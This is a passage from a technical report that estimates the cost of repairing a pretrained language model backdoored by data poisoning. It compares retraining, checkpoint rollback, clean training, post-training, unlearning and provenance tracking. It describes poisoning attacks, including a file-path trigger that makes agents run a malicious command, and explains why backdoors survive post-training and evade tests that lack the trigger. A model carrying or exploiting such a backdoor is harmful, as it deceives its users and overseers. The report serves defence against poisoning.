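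K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter dense model from a university in Abu Dhabi, is even closer in size to the reference case. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) reports 12.25 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 2.7 trillion of mid-training, a stage that uses more specialized text and longer documents. The two stages together take 6.29 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula.

During pretraining, K2-V2's developers recalculated intermediate results to save memory. Doing the same throughout the reference run would require 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at 40% of the chips' peak speed, that would take 5.9 million H100-hours, compared with 4.4 million without the recalculation.

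K2-V2 also had to repeat part of its training. When the model's error rose sharply and stayed high, a monitoring program restarted the job from the last good checkpoint. Most of these spikes came in the first 40% of training. Apertus had no major spikes and rolled back only once, for a numerical error that its developers blamed on faulty hardware. A developer therefore can't know in advance how much of a run it will have to repeat.

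### The bill in dollars and days

The next table combines these GPU-hours with H100 rental prices from October and November 2026. The Apertus and Llama developers reported the hours, and the costs and days are calculated from them.

| Case | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Calculated cost | Days on 4,096 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Apertus, main run only | 6.0 million | $2.74 | $16.4 million | 61 |
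| Middle: Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | $3.10 | $21.7 million | 71 |
| High: Apertus, 90-day estimate | 8.85 million | $3.53 | $31.2 million | 90 |

The low case is optimistic because it leaves out overhead. A developer who has never trained a model at this scale will probably pay close to the high figure, or more.

Spheron calculates a much higher cost of $41.4 million for the same 7.0 million hours, using its own July 2026 price of $5.915 an hour for the H200. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory but the same peak arithmetic speed. Spheron suggests a one-year commitment could cut the bill to between $21 million and $25 million. Developers renting several thousand GPUs would normally negotiate a contract, so the hourly list price and an index only approximate what they would pay.

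Using more GPUs shortens the run, but with diminishing returns. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that, in tests with a constant batch size, each GPU in a 4,096-GPU cluster did about 80% as much work as each GPU in a group of 32. Training on 32 GPUs would be more efficient, but the run would take about 16 years.

More machines can't shorten the run indefinitely, because training steps have to happen in order. Apertus took about 1.1 million steps. At one second per step, far faster than its actual pace, the run would still take almost 13 days.

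Electricity is a small part of the cost. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that pretraining used 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh), assuming 560 watts for each GPU module. This matches the 90-day estimate, since 8.85 million GPU-hours at 560 watts comes to 4.95 GWh. The figure excludes cooling and the rest of the data centre.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives figures for Olmo 3, an open model family, that include more of that overhead. The 32-billion-parameter base model accounts for 1.12 million H100-hours and 1.51 GWh, or 1.35 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour. At that rate, the middle case would use about 9.5 GWh. The electricity would cost only about $570,000 at six cents per kilowatt-hour, and rental prices already include it.

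### Fewer tokens, owned chips and newer chips

Training on less text is the cheapest way to shorten the run. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla after the DeepMind model it came from, is that about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a given amount of training compute. For 70 billion parameters that means 1.4 trillion tokens, which reduces the compute to 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP and the cost to between $1.5 million and $2.9 million.

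Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model suggests that the cost could be lower still. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, according to Meta figures quoted in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Adjusted for model size and chip speed, that is about 350,000 H100-hours, compared with 650,000 when scaling down the Llama 3.1 figure.

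Retraining on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would save about $20 million, but the new model would be noticeably weaker than the one it replaced. Developers go far beyond the Chinchilla ratio because extra training improves a model without making it more expensive to run, which matters if it will answer billions of questions.

Owning the chips makes the cost look lower. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a tool for modelling machine-learning hardware, includes a worked example with 512 H100s bought at $30,000 each and written off over three years. Thirty days of use costs about $440,000, or $1.19 per GPU-hour, of which four cents is electricity. That would pay for only part of the reference model's training, which needs 7 million GPU-hours, or about 19 months on 512 H100s.

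At $1.19 an hour, the middle case falls from $21.7 million to $8.3 million. The example leaves out networking equipment, buildings and staff, and assumes the chips are in use every hour for three years. If they were idle 30% of the time, each useful hour would cost about $1.67. The developer would also need $123 million up front to buy 4,096 H100s at the example's purchase price.

Newer chips would shorten the run but may not make it cheaper. At the same utilization, the B200's higher peak speed would cut the run from 7.0 million H100 GPU-hours to about 3.1 million B200 GPU-hours, or from 71 days to 31 on 4,096 GPUs. It would cost $21 million to $29 million at the B200 prices used here, compared with $19 million to $25 million on H100s. Spheron puts the B200 cost at $52.5 million, but it uses the H100's GPU-hours without adjusting for the B200's speed, which it acknowledges is conservative.

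| Variation | GPU-hours | Calculated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens, rented H100s | 6.0–8.85 million | $16.4–31.2 million |
| 1.4 trillion tokens, rented H100s | 0.56–0.83 million | $1.5–2.9 million |
| 15 trillion tokens, owned H100s at $1.19 | 6.0–8.85 million | $7.1–10.5 million |
| 15 trillion tokens, rented B200s | 2.6–3.9 million | $18.3–37.0 million |

Less precise arithmetic could reduce these costs. Recent chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, and the Apertus team's training sped up by about 26% when it switched to 8-bit late in the run. After roughly 300 billion tokens in that format, the model's error rose sharply, and the team rolled back and returned to 16-bit. If it had to repeat all of those tokens, which were 2% of the run, the experiment wasted roughly 95,000 GPU-hours, worth about $300,000.

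Training in 8-bit arithmetic worked well on a much smaller model. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900, using 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work and consumer graphics cards at about 31 cents an hour. At the same price per FLOP, the reference run would cost $2.6 million. That price is unlikely to carry over to a 70-billion-parameter model, because its training state takes up nearly 900 gigabytes of memory. The model would have to be spread over at least 28 of these 32-gigabyte cards, which would then spend much of their time exchanging data. Still, the result suggests that retraining could become much cheaper if cheap hardware gets better at handling large models.

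### What the compute bill leaves out

The developer also has to repeat post-training. This took about 4,000 of EngGPT2's 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%. Training the largest Olmo 3 base model to reason at length took another 96,561 GPU-hours, 8.6% as many as training the base model. At these percentages, post-training in the middle case would take 110,000 to 600,000 GPU-hours and cost $350,000 to $1.9 million.

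The percentages could be too low for a current model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimates that generating a token, checking it against a reference copy of the model and training on it takes up to 10 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 per token in pretraining. Generating answers was the main reason post-training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary chat version.

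Evaluation also has to start again. The new model will have different parameters and may fail in different ways, so the developer can't rely on the old model's safety results.

Rebuilding the corpus is cheap compared with retraining the model. Spheron puts the computing cost of filtering and deduplication at $560 to $790 per trillion tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, that comes to $8,400 to $11,850, not including the cost of deciding what to remove. Spheron's page gives the total as $8.4 million to $11.9 million, apparently by mistake.

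Retraining with a proven recipe should need far fewer people than creating the original model, mainly to keep the cluster working and to test the result. Research and development staff account for 29–49% of the cost of creating a frontier model, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited by Spheron. If the $21.7 million compute bill were the rest of the budget, staff would add between $9 million and $21 million at that share, but much of that money goes into experiments that a developer wouldn't need to repeat.

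The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Post-training and evaluation follow a 90-day run, and the developer must either keep the suspect model in service throughout or withdraw it. A company with no replacement might lose more in revenue than it spends on GPUs. Retraining also takes seven million H100-hours that the developer could otherwise use to train Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 almost five times, or to complete nearly a quarter of the 405-billion-parameter run.

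Developers sometimes retrain after finding a problem, at least when the models are small. The developers of Pythia, the open model family used in one of the poisoning experiments, trained two sets of models and then had to train both again. *Pythia* (2023) reports a total of 544,280 A100-hours, four times the 136,070 needed for one set. Retraining doubled the compute they used, but the total was still less than a tenth of what the reference model needs.

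### The same corpus produces the same backdoor

Retraining discards the old model's backdoor, but the new model will be trained on any poisoned documents still in the corpus. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size they tried, so changing the initial random parameters or the document order is unlikely to help.

Retraining might change how well the backdoor works, since the success rate of Hu and colleagues' rare-character trigger varied from 3.8% to 20.0% across three equally poisoned models. A developer could spend $22 million on retraining and end up with either a weaker or a stronger backdoor.

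The developer therefore has to find the poison, or at least exclude the source it came from, before paying for the run. It doesn't necessarily have to find every document. If an attacker planted n documents and the model can safely read s of them, the share to remove is:

1 − s/n

Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. If that is the safe number, a developer would have to remove 60% of 250 planted documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. The safe number could be different for a larger model or another kind of backdoor, and the developer usually doesn't know how many documents the attacker planted. A search that finds 900 poisoned documents might have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

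Poisoned documents left in the corpus could be more dangerous if they are repeated. The K2 Team removed duplicate documents but then repeated those that had appeared many times on the web, on the theory that people copy good text. A document with a few dozen copies was included five times. Under that rule, the model could be exposed 250 times to 50 surviving poisoned documents with that many copies, although repeating one document five times may have less effect than training on five different ones.

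If the developer fails to remove enough poison, it has to pay for the run again. If each attempt independently has a probability q of removing enough, the average cost of getting a clean model is the cost of one run divided by q. With a 50% chance each time, the middle case rises from $21.7 million to $43.4 million. If the developer changes nothing, q is close to zero, and the expected cost grows without bound as q approaches zero. The calculation also assumes that the developer has a reliable test for whether the backdoor is gone.

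Poison is easiest to find when the developer added it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues released their synthetic pretraining data for research on poisoning and memorization as a separate dataset, so anyone retraining Apertus could leave out exactly those documents. An attacker won't provide such a list, but a developer that knows how the poison got in can exclude everything that came in the same way. If it came through comment sections, the developer could drop every page with comments and, going by Graf and colleagues' 3.4%, still keep most of the corpus.

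A developer could also reduce the poison without finding it, by training on a random sample of the corpus. A sample of 1.4 trillion tokens from the 15 trillion would contain about 23 of 250 poisoned documents, well below the number that worked in experiments. Training on the sample would cost about $2 million, but the model would be weaker. An attacker who planted about 2,700 documents in the full corpus would also defeat the method, because the sample would again contain about 250. If the attack depends on the poison's share of the corpus instead of the number of documents, sampling wouldn't help, because the share would stay the same.

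## Repairs that cost less than full retraining

Instead of retraining a poisoned 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, a developer can return to a saved copy from partway through training, train the existing model further on clean text, rely on post-training to overwrite the backdoor, or try unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data. The dollar figures below multiply each repair's share of the compute for a full pretraining run by $21.7 million, the middle estimate for that run.

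### Going back to a checkpoint

A developer can undo poisoning with the checkpoints that protect a run against crashes. The developer loads the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on any poisoned documents, removes those documents from the remaining data, and trains to the end again. The repair costs as much as the part of the run that came after that checkpoint.

If the developer shuffled the corpus, that is nearly all of it. Think of the run as a line with n poisoned documents dropped on it at random. They cut the line into n + 1 pieces of the same average length, so the first document comes, on average, 1/(n + 1) of the way along. With 250 documents:

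1/251 = 0.4%

Starting from that point would save about 28,000 of 7 million GPU-hours, worth $86,000. The developer would still pay for the other 99.6%.

The developer could save more by tolerating some poison. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, and the model reaches the 101st, on average, 40% of the way through the run. Restarting from that point would save $8.7 million. But 100 documents may not be safe for a larger model, and the developer would need to know where nearly all the poison was.

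Rollback costs much less when the poison entered late in training. If the developer used the bad source only in the last 10% of training, the repair costs about 10% as much as the run, or $2.2 million, plus new post-training. Many developers save some sources for the end. K2-V2's mid-training stage made up 18% of its tokens, and repeating a stage of that size would cost about $3.9 million.

To replay training without the poisoned documents, the developer needs a record of which documents the model read at each step, and checkpoints that include the optimizer state (the running averages used to set the size of each adjustment). *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that keeps a 32-byte log entry for each microbatch (a small group of sequences processed together) and a list of document identifiers in training order. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, each on a single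 GPU, the system could replay training without the deleted text and reproduce the expected parameters exactly. According to the paper's analysis, deleting many randomly scattered items requires a nearly complete replay.

These records would be cheap to store for the reference model. At eight bytes per identifier, a list of 15 billion documents takes up 120 gigabytes. A log entry for every 4,096-token sequence would add about as much, and storing both would cost less than $10 a month. Each checkpoint takes up nearly 900 gigabytes. Keeping one for every 1% of the run would cost about $2,100 a month, while keeping all 4,400 that a schedule like Apertus's would produce would cost about $91,000 a month. A run on thousands of GPUs would be harder to reproduce exactly, but a developer removing poison only needs the new model to be clean.

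Splitting the corpus in advance can also limit how much training a developer has to repeat. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques, describes a framework called SISA, in which the developer trains a separate model on each part of the data, combines the models' answers, and later retrains only the models whose parts contained the unwanted data. Randomly scattered poison defeats this too, because each of ten parts would contain about 25 of the 250 documents and every model would need retraining. Twenty-five documents might be too few to backdoor any of the models, but each model would be trained on only a tenth of the text, and answering a question would require running all ten.

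### More training on clean text

A developer can continue training a model on text free of poison without knowing the trigger or which documents were poisoned. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, the 6.9-billion-parameter model that they had taught to switch from English to German. They began clean training once the trigger worked almost every time, and continued for at least 1,700 steps, or 1.2% of Pythia's full schedule. The same share of the reference run would cost about $260,000.

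The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches. In one case, the backdoor weakened faster than in another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The paper reports only three such comparisons and gives no explanation for the difference.

In another test, the model trained on five batches made up entirely of poison near the end of its schedule, then finished with about 1,000 clean steps. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically with clean training, so if that pattern continued, going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would lower it only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000 had. The backdoor was still present when training ended. The learning rate is lowest late in a run, so a higher one might have erased the backdoor faster, with more risk to the rest of the model.

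Clean training also made the backdoor harder to notice. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This soon became rare, but the real trigger continued to work.

The results were better for a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. It is unclear whether that much clean data would remove a backdoor learned in pretraining, and they describe eventual removal only as a possibility in certain settings.

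### What ordinary post-training leaves behind

Post-training adds no cost as a repair, because the developer does it anyway. But it can't remove a backdoor found in a finished model, since that backdoor has already survived post-training.

Hu and colleagues tested their command-line agents after each of three clean post-training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and commands, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks a program could check. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the three stages took about 101 GPU-hours, or 5.8% of what pretraining took. At the same ratio, post-training the reference model would cost about $1.3 million.

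The success rates below are averages of three training runs with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, again with 32 tries at each prompt.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
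| Rare characters, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Fine-tuning made the backdoor much more visible, apparently because the model couldn't follow the test's chat format before then. A developer who tested the rare-character trigger straight after pretraining would have found almost nothing. The later stages changed little, apart from small drops after reinforcement learning in three of the four rows. Persistence also depended on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. With a different style of poison, the file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts after the largest model went through the same post-training.

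In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor that survived post-training was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite for biased company preferences. At a poison share of 0.1%, fine-tuning on clean conversations left 40% of the shift caused by poisoning in their 65-million-parameter model, compared with 4% and 14% in their models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, respectively.

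The difference may come from what the models learned from the poison. A preference for Boeing affects answers to ordinary questions, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may change it, but clean post-training data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such rare associations through later training. The two groups also used different models, data and measures of success, so comparing their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

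Post-training seems to work better when it targets the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their German backdoor with simulated safety training that paired German questions with English answers. In Pythia, this took only 250 small updates. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that had learned the backdoor through fine-tuning, about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but would have to know what the bad behaviour was.

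### Unlearning

Researchers developed unlearning largely for privacy, so that a company could honour a request to delete someone's data without retraining its model. The developer supplies a forget set, the list of training examples whose influence it wants to remove. Most methods are approximate and adjust the finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on those examples.

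When unlearning is used against poisoning, the forget set is the list of poisoned documents, which the developer usually doesn't have. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) points out that unlearning research generally assumes a known forget set, although ordinary data pipelines lose the link between a training record and its author. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for removing triggers in the more realistic case where the developer has identified only some of the poison. The method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier technique.

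The simplest method, gradient ascent, is training in reverse: it adjusts the parameters to make the text in the forget set less likely. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on clean data, so that the program minimizes:

loss on clean data − loss on the forget set

This takes very little compute compared with pretraining. Five passes over 250 documents of 1,680 tokens would take less than one H100-hour, including a comparison with the original model, although a model this size has to be spread over several GPUs. The bigger drawback is the damage to everything else the model has learned in the same parameters.

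Xue measured this damage by trying to remove three editors' contributions, one at a time, from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on questions and answers from 10,000 Chinese Wikipedia pages. Negative preference optimization trains a model away from the answers listed in a forget set. With exact forget sets, it raised perplexity on the text to be forgotten from 4.5 to between 7.3 and 8.3, but it also raised perplexity on the text to be kept from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0. Random forget sets of the same size did more damage, raising perplexity on the text to be kept to 7.4 or 7.5.

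The model also hadn't forgotten much. Given parts of answers from the exact forget sets, it could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers, compared with 76% before unlearning. A second method, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the unwanted text, did little damage but also caused little forgetting.

These were single runs, and Wikipedia is a hard case because many pages repeat the same facts. The three editors had also supplied between 5% and 36% of the fine-tuning tokens, far more than any plausible attacker would. A rare trigger phrase might be easier to remove. Still, the experiment shows that an accurate list of documents isn't enough by itself.

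Gradient ascent can change the answer a backdoor trigger produces without removing the trigger's effect. Suppose an attacker has taught a classifier to call any film review positive if it contains "marmalade lighthouse". Gradient ascent makes "positive" less likely for those reviews, which necessarily makes "negative" more likely, so the model may start calling them all negative. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) call this trigger shifting in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. The usual test counts only how often the trigger produces the attacker's original answer, so the model would pass.

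One repair trains the model to respond the same way to each text with and without the trigger. It reduced trigger shifting on three text-classification datasets, but it requires the trigger or a good reconstruction of it. The tests covered only classification, and a chatbot has far more possible responses than a classifier has labels.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence for pretrained language models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They studied six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors that changed the output's language, mood or capitalization, or made the model print a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they added its trigger to 1% of otherwise ordinary texts and kept the normal continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took only twenty training steps, whereas the same number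 of steps on clean text alone had no effect.

Those twenty steps covered 84 million tokens. Training the reference model on that many tokens would take about 25 H100-hours at typical utilization and cost less than $100.

Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the trigger for French. The same happened in Gaperon, a model whose developers had planted both language triggers during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer could plant and then remove its own backdoors, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's. Planting them for 50 steps and removing them for 20, as the team did, would cost about $300 on the reference model.

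This training would cost little as a precaution, but it would be unreliable. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others, and the malicious command in Hu and colleagues' attack is also close to a fixed string. The triggers that Bouger and colleagues planted all consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned only to ignore odd three-word phrases, and the training might do nothing against a trigger that is a file path.

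Unlearning can also give different results on models trained on the same data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned four copies of a base model on the same data in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The models forgot at different rates. The paper also proves that, for a simplified linear model, the predictions can diverge exponentially as unlearning continues. A procedure that worked on a small test model might therefore fail on the real one. *MUBox* (2025) tested image classifiers whose owners had already identified the poisoned data, and found that success also varied with the type of poisoning.

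A developer could also leave the parameters alone and block whatever the model learned from a bad source. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to associate their answers with tags for five datasets. When a developer put one dataset's tag in the prompt, the model refused nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost no others. But the developer has to build in the tags during training, using extra versions of each example, and doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would at least double the training cost. Mo, Liu and colleagues tested the method only in instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and didn't try to block a hidden trigger.

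### Checking that the backdoor has gone

A tester who doesn't know the trigger may be unable to tell a repaired model from a poisoned one. Without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on other prompts. After pretraining, their average benchmark scores were within one percentage point of the clean models' scores. A developer that ran those tests before and after a repair would learn whether the repair had damaged the model, but almost nothing about whether it had removed the backdoor.

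A developer could test a repair by planting its own backdoor and checking whether the repair removes it. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because Bouger and colleagues found that some backdoors survived training that removed others.

Even when the trigger is known, testing leaves some doubt about whether a repair has worked. If 300 independent triggered prompts produce no bad responses, the tester can be 95% confident only that the attack succeeds on less than about 1% of similar prompts. The tester also has to look for any unusual change in behaviour, in case the trigger has shifted, and repeat the test after post-training.

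Rollback depends less on these tests. If the developer knows which documents were poisoned and has records showing that the new run left them out, there is good reason to expect a clean model even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. The remaining uncertainty is whether the list of poisoned documents was complete.

### Cost, information and evidence

A developer that knows the trigger should probably try unlearning first, since it costs almost nothing and the developer can test the result. If it knows only that a bad source entered late in training, rollback is the safer choice. If it knows neither, it has to use methods that may leave the backdoor in place. The costs below exclude staff, evaluation and, for rollback, new post-training.

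| Repair | Share of pretraining compute | Cost for the reference model | What the developer needs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, 250 documents spread at random | 99.6% | $21.6 million | List of poisoned documents, data order, early checkpoint | Strong if the list is complete; exact replay tested up to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Rollback, bad source used only in the last 10% | 10% | $2.2 million | Identity of the source, data order, late checkpoint | Same as above |
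| Clean continued training | 1.2% in the main test | $260,000 | Clean text | Weak; slow, partial fading at 6.9 billion parameters |
| Ordinary post-training | 5.8% in the agent study | $1.3 million, already in the budget | Clean post-training data | Conflicting; agent backdoors survived, preferences mostly faded |
| Post-training against a known behaviour | Well under 0.1% | Negligible | Description of the behaviour | Moderate; two models, one simple behaviour |
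| Unlearning from a list of documents | Well under 0.1% | Negligible | Forget set | Weak; single runs at 1.7 billion parameters, no backdoor |
| Unlearning a known trigger | Under 0.001% | Less than $100 | The trigger | Good up to 8 billion parameters, for simple behaviours |
| Planting and removing other backdoors | About 0.002% | About $300 | Nothing about the attack | Weak; worked for some behaviours, with similar triggers |

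## Tracking where training data came from

A developer that has found one poisoned document needs to know what else came from the same source. Suppose a tester finds a web page that teaches a model to rhyme whenever it sees the phrase "marmalade lighthouse". If the developer kept each page's address and author through every processing step, it can list everything else from that site or account within hours. Without those records, it can't tell which of the nearly 15 billion other documents share the page's source.

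Keeping records of where the training data came from would add at most a few thousand dollars to the cost of preparing the reference corpus, based on an extrapolation from small tests. Reconstructing this information from the finished model could cost as much as pretraining.

### Four levels of record

A developer can record where training data came from at the level of whole datasets, the websites or other sources inside them, single documents, or the range of tokens each document fills in the training files.

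| Level | Question it answers after an incident | Storage for the reference corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Did the model train on this collection, and on which version? | A few kilobytes |
| Source or domain | How much of the corpus came from this site? | 60 GB |
| Document | Which page did this passage come from, and what else came from the same page or author? | 1.7 TB |
| Token range | Which parts of the packed training files hold that page's text? | 60 GB |

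These sizes are calculated for 15 billion documents. Each document's record would take four bytes for a site number, 32 for a fingerprint of the text, 80 for a web address and four for the length in tokens. Storing all the records would cost about $41 a month.

Most existing tools trace data only to a dataset or file. Xue surveyed nine and found that popular ones such as DVC and LakeFS track versions of files or datasets but can't find one author's contributions. Other tools track experiments. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes one called yProv4ML, which logs a training run's settings, results and output files. A developer could use it to find out which run produced a suspect model, but not which web page caused the problem.

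Padovani and colleagues think developers neglect provenance because collecting it slows their work, takes effort to set up and brings no immediate benefit. The benefit against poisoning is especially remote, since provenance helps only if someone poisons the corpus and the attack is noticed.

*IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, discloses more than most papers about what a source-level record leaves out. The model's corpus of about 100 billion tokens includes 25 billion from the filtered open web and 60 billion from general collections. The paper lists the web text's cutoff date, filter thresholds and deduplication details as unavailable. For the general collections, even the names and versions are missing. About 20 billion tokens are transformed versions of other text, and the records don't show whether each version replaced its original or was added alongside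 it. If an original page turned out to be poisoned, these records wouldn't be enough to find its rewritten copies.

### Following a document through OriginBlame

Xue's OriginBlame, the system behind one of the unlearning experiments, keeps records for both documents and token ranges. It uses authorship information already available from the source, such as Wikipedia's edit history. The developer registers each author, then each source file with its authors, licence and year. OriginBlame keeps this information from being lost in the pipeline, but it doesn't work out who wrote a text.

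Just before the pipeline writes a document to disk, an added line of code computes the document's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint of its text. The chance that any two of 15 billion different documents share a hash is about 10^-57. OriginBlame saves the hash with the identifiers of the document's sources, which are linked to their authors. A document assembled from several sources can be linked to each of them.

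Information about where a document came from is usually lost after tokenization, when a packing program joins the documents into long files. Standard tools keep the boundaries between documents but discard the authorship information. OriginBlame writes a separate index that lists, in order, each document's length in tokens and its sources. Adding up the lengths gives each document's position. If the first three documents have 900, 1,200 and 700 tokens, the third fills positions 2,101 to 2,800.

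Indexing sources by their position in the corpus saves a lot of space because no token needs its own label, but the index works only while the text stays in the same order. A developer that repacks the corpus has to rebuild the index. If the training program shuffles the packed text, the developer also needs a log of the new order.

A developer can then query the records in either direction. Given a line in a data file, OriginBlame recomputes the hash, looks it up and follows the links to the sources and authors. Given an author, it follows the links in reverse and lists every document by that author. The developer can mark the author as revoked and export a file with one bit per document, in which a 1 means "remove". For the reference corpus, that file would be 1.9 GB. It could serve as the forget set for unlearning or the list of documents to leave out of a new run.

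Xue used 10,000 Chinese Wikipedia pages to test how much data this precision saves. One contributor had worked on 99 of them. A developer who knew only that this person's text was somewhere in the dataset would have to discard all 10,000 pages, 101 times as many as necessary. For a bot that had edited 7,953 pages, discarding everything would remove only 1.3 times as many as necessary. Both figures describe deleting the whole dataset, but for different contributors, although the paper's abstract presents them as a fall from 101× to 1.3×. Discarding 15 billion documents to remove 250 poisoned ones would remove 60 million times as many as necessary.

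Even filtering with the document-level record removes some innocent text. In the test, every page that the chosen contributors had edited also had other authors, whose work would be removed too.

### What the tracking costs

Xue added OriginBlame to two common data-processing frameworks, Datatrove and HuggingFace Datasets, and ran them on up to 219,555 Wikipedia pages. The storage column compares the size of the packed training files with and without their provenance records.

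| Pages | Tokens | Slowdown, Datatrove | Slowdown, HuggingFace | Storage, Datatrove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 million | 13.8% | 2.0% | 1.33× |
| 10,000 | 25.9 million | 19.0% | 2.5% | 1.29× |
| 100,000 | 302.4 million | 13.4% | 1.3% | 1.24× |
| 219,555 | 712.4 million | 2.1% | 4.0% | 1.23× |

The slowdowns follow no clear trend, so the 2.1% in the last row isn't good evidence that tracking slows processing less as size increases. The slowdown also depends on the type of text. On source code from the Linux kernel, Datatrove ran 25.9% to 41.2% slower because the files were small and quick to process, so tracking took up a larger share of the time. HuggingFace slowed by 1% at most. The storage ratio was lower for code, at 1.06× or less.

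Nobody seems to have published measurements of document-level tracking on trillions of tokens. The reference corpus is about 21,000 times as large as Xue's biggest test, so the following figures are extrapolations.

In a test on Wikipedia pages, OriginBlame's provenance records brought total storage to 1.23 times that of the tokens alone. At two bytes per token, the records took up about 0.46 bytes per token, or 1,500 bytes per page. For the reference corpus, scaling by tokens gives 6.9 TB and scaling by pages gives 22 TB. The estimates differ because the average Wikipedia page in the test was three times as long as the average document in the reference corpus. Bulk storage would cost $160 to $515 a month. Both size estimates are well above the 1.8 TB for a minimal record, partly because OriginBlame stores names, email addresses and licences as readable text, and a Wikipedia page can have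 dozens of contributors.

Spheron estimated the computing cost of filtering and deduplicating 15 trillion tokens at $8,400 to $11,850. A 1.3% drop in speed would add about $110 to the lower figure. A 19% drop, which makes the job take 23% longer, would add about $2,800 to the higher one. The worst slowdown on kernel code would add $8,300. These increases assume that filtering slows down as much as tokenizing did, which Xue didn't test.

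Searches might become inconveniently slow before they became expensive. Listing everything by one author took 80 milliseconds on 219,555 records, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records. At that rate, searching 15 billion records would take about an hour and a half. That is tolerable after an incident, but a developer making many searches would want a better index.

The programmers' time probably costs more than the machines. Xue's adapter takes about five lines of code per framework, but a real pipeline has many steps, and any of them can break the link between the data and its source. When Xue randomly edited, deleted and inserted lines after tracking, exact hashes relinked about 85% of the file. Matching the remaining lines by similarity of meaning raised this to 96–98%. The edited lines only had some letters swapped, whereas a language model that rewrites a page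 may leave little of the original wording to match.

OriginBlame also records only a direct link from raw source to final output, without the steps between. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that logs what every step did to each record. For instance, that would help a developer find which filter let a batch of poisoned data through.

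If forty sites carry the same poisoned passage and deduplication leaves one copy, the pipeline should still record all forty addresses. Otherwise the developer may blame only the site that copy came from and miss the other 39.

Developers have to start tracking provenance before they build the corpus. Xue says that users can't add it to an existing dataset. So far, OriginBlame can automatically read authorship only from Wikipedia's format, and support for Common Crawl is still planned.

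### Hashes against pages that change

Hashes can also protect datasets that are only lists of links. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can change the items hosted there before users download them. Carlini and colleagues proposed that the publisher include a SHA-256 hash of each item as first collected. The user's program then hashes each download and discards any that don't match.

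Hashing 60 TB would cost less than $2 in processor time on the reference server. At an assumed 1 GB per second per core, it would take about 17 core-hours. Reading the files from disk would probably take longer than hashing them. The hashes would fill 480 GB and cost $11 a month to store.

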